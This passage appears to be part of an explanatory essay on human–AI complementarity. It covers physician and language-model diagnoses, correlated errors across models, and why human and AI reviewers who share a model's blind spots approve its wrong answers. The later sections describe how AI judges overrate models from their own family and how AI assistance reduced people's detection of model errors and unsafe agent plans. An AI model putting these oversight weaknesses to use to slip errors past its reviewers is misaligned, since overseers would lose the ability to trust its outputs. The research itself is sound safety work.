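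In one task from the same paper, people did have extra information. They looked at photographs of groups who had tried to escape from a puzzle room and guessed which groups had succeeded. The algorithms had only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. The best predictor that Alur and colleagues built was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of people. Yet people's guesses were related to the outcome within each group of photographs that the algorithms could not reliably tell apart. This held when the comparison covered every decision tree with up to five levels, not just a few particular algorithms.

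### Physicians and language models

A physician and a language model can diagnose a written case from exactly the same text. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 such cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. They had 40,762 physician responses, and asked five language models for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, all now several generations old.

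A physician or model missed a case if their list did not include the correct diagnosis. Physicians missed 49% of cases on average. The table compares the models with the most and the fewest misses.

| | Most misses | Fewest misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model missed | 54% | 34% |
| Share of those cases in which a physician listed the diagnosis | 38% | 30% |
| Cases in which a physician could fill the model's gap, as a share of all cases | 21% | 10% |

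If physicians and models had missed cases independently, physicians would have listed the diagnosis in 51% of the cases a model missed. The actual shares of 30% and 38% imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's misses and a model's. Many of the same cases were therefore hard for both, but each could still correct many of the other's mistakes.

The two columns also suggest that physicians have less to add as models improve. The better model made fewer errors, and physicians got a smaller share of those cases right, which halved the proportion of cases in which a physician had something to contribute. Both models came from the same period, so this comparison doesn't measure progress over time. But if newer models follow the same pattern, the share of cases where physicians can help will shrink faster than the models' error rate.

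Zöller and colleagues also combined the lists. They gave each diagnosis points according to its rank, and gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on other cases. Adding one physician's list improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. The gain was smallest for the best model. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

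This is partly because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so when a physician and a model are both wrong, they often give different diagnoses. The correct diagnosis then needs only a little support from several sources to rank first.

The researchers combined the physicians' and models' lists afterwards, so no physician in this study saw a model's answer. The results therefore show what a good rule for combining lists can achieve, not how well a doctor using a chatbot would do. The models always listed five diagnoses, while physicians could list just one, so some of the physicians' misses may be due to their shorter lists. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for real clinics, because the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value.

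### Models that fail together

Another opinion from a second model costs less than one from a physician, but the second model's errors tend to overlap more with the first model's. In Zöller and colleagues' data, the language models agreed with each other more than with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong.

Shi and colleagues found a similar difference in 2026 with more recent models. On their questions about AI safety, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. They left out datasets on which a model had scored 70% or more in screening, so people probably had more model errors to correct than they would on typical questions. Steyvers and colleagues had also found, in 2022, that the errors of image-recognition networks correlated more with each other than with people's errors.

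Much larger comparisons exist for models alone. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, while random choices would agree 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a different set of questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

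Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

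Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key contains a mistake, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error. As models improve, such cases make up a growing share of their apparent errors. An unusually plausible wrong option would also produce agreement, but in that case the models do share a weakness.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because including weaker models would also lower the vote's accuracy. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this doesn't mean the models collectively knew the answers. If each question had four options, 15 random guessers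 would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

The X-ray study shows why adding a different kind of judge can help. All eight algorithms wrongly diagnosed atelectasis in the same 42 patients, so no vote among them could have corrected these errors. The first radiologist corrected 18 of them but missed the condition in 17 other patients.

### Reviewers who share a model's blind spots

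Shared errors matter most when one judge checks another's work. AI developers rely on people, and increasingly on other AI models, to rate a model's outputs during training and testing. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the model will approve its wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues measured this by using one model, the judge, as the answer key for marking the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer that both gave counted as correct. This effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company or family. Judges underrated more accurate models, because correct answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

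The more strongly a reviewer's errors correlate with a model's, the fewer of the model's mistakes the reviewer could catch. If each is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the reviewer knows the right answer to 65% of the questions that the model gets wrong. That share falls to 38% with a correlation of 0.41, as between people and models in Shi and colleagues' data, and to 26% with a correlation of 0.60, as between the two models.

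In that study, groups of three people working without AI help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Shi and colleagues then tested two ways of giving people help from the models. In the first, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. With this help, people were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own. In the second, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The corresponding share fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it.

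With help, people did better on the questions that the models got right but became much worse at correcting the models' errors, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that decline. When people judged whether an AI agent's detailed plan was unsafe, they recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

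Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On a test of whether AI statements were deceptive, people who chose from Sonnet's list of suggestions picked the right answer only 11% of the time when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. Shi and colleagues didn't design these comparisons to isolate the effect of the help, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

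In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people.

On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were instead more accurate than the AI, judging 71.3% correctly compared with its 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is complementary performance. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

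They also tested nine ways for the AI to help people with the uncertain sentences. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. The only method that significantly improved on this was showing people the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, without its reasoning or verdict, which raised accuracy to 73.3%. It helped people on the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and did no measurable harm on those it had misjudged. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right, but significantly worse than people without help where it was wrong.

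The combined system reached 91.3% when it used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. However, Jain and colleagues collected these votes later than the unaided ones, and many participants may have had practice by then. In a subsequent round, unaided individuals were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Seeing the evidence no longer improved people's accuracy significantly, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. The combined system reached 90.3% in that round with unaided people, so practice may account for some of the earlier rise to 91.3%.
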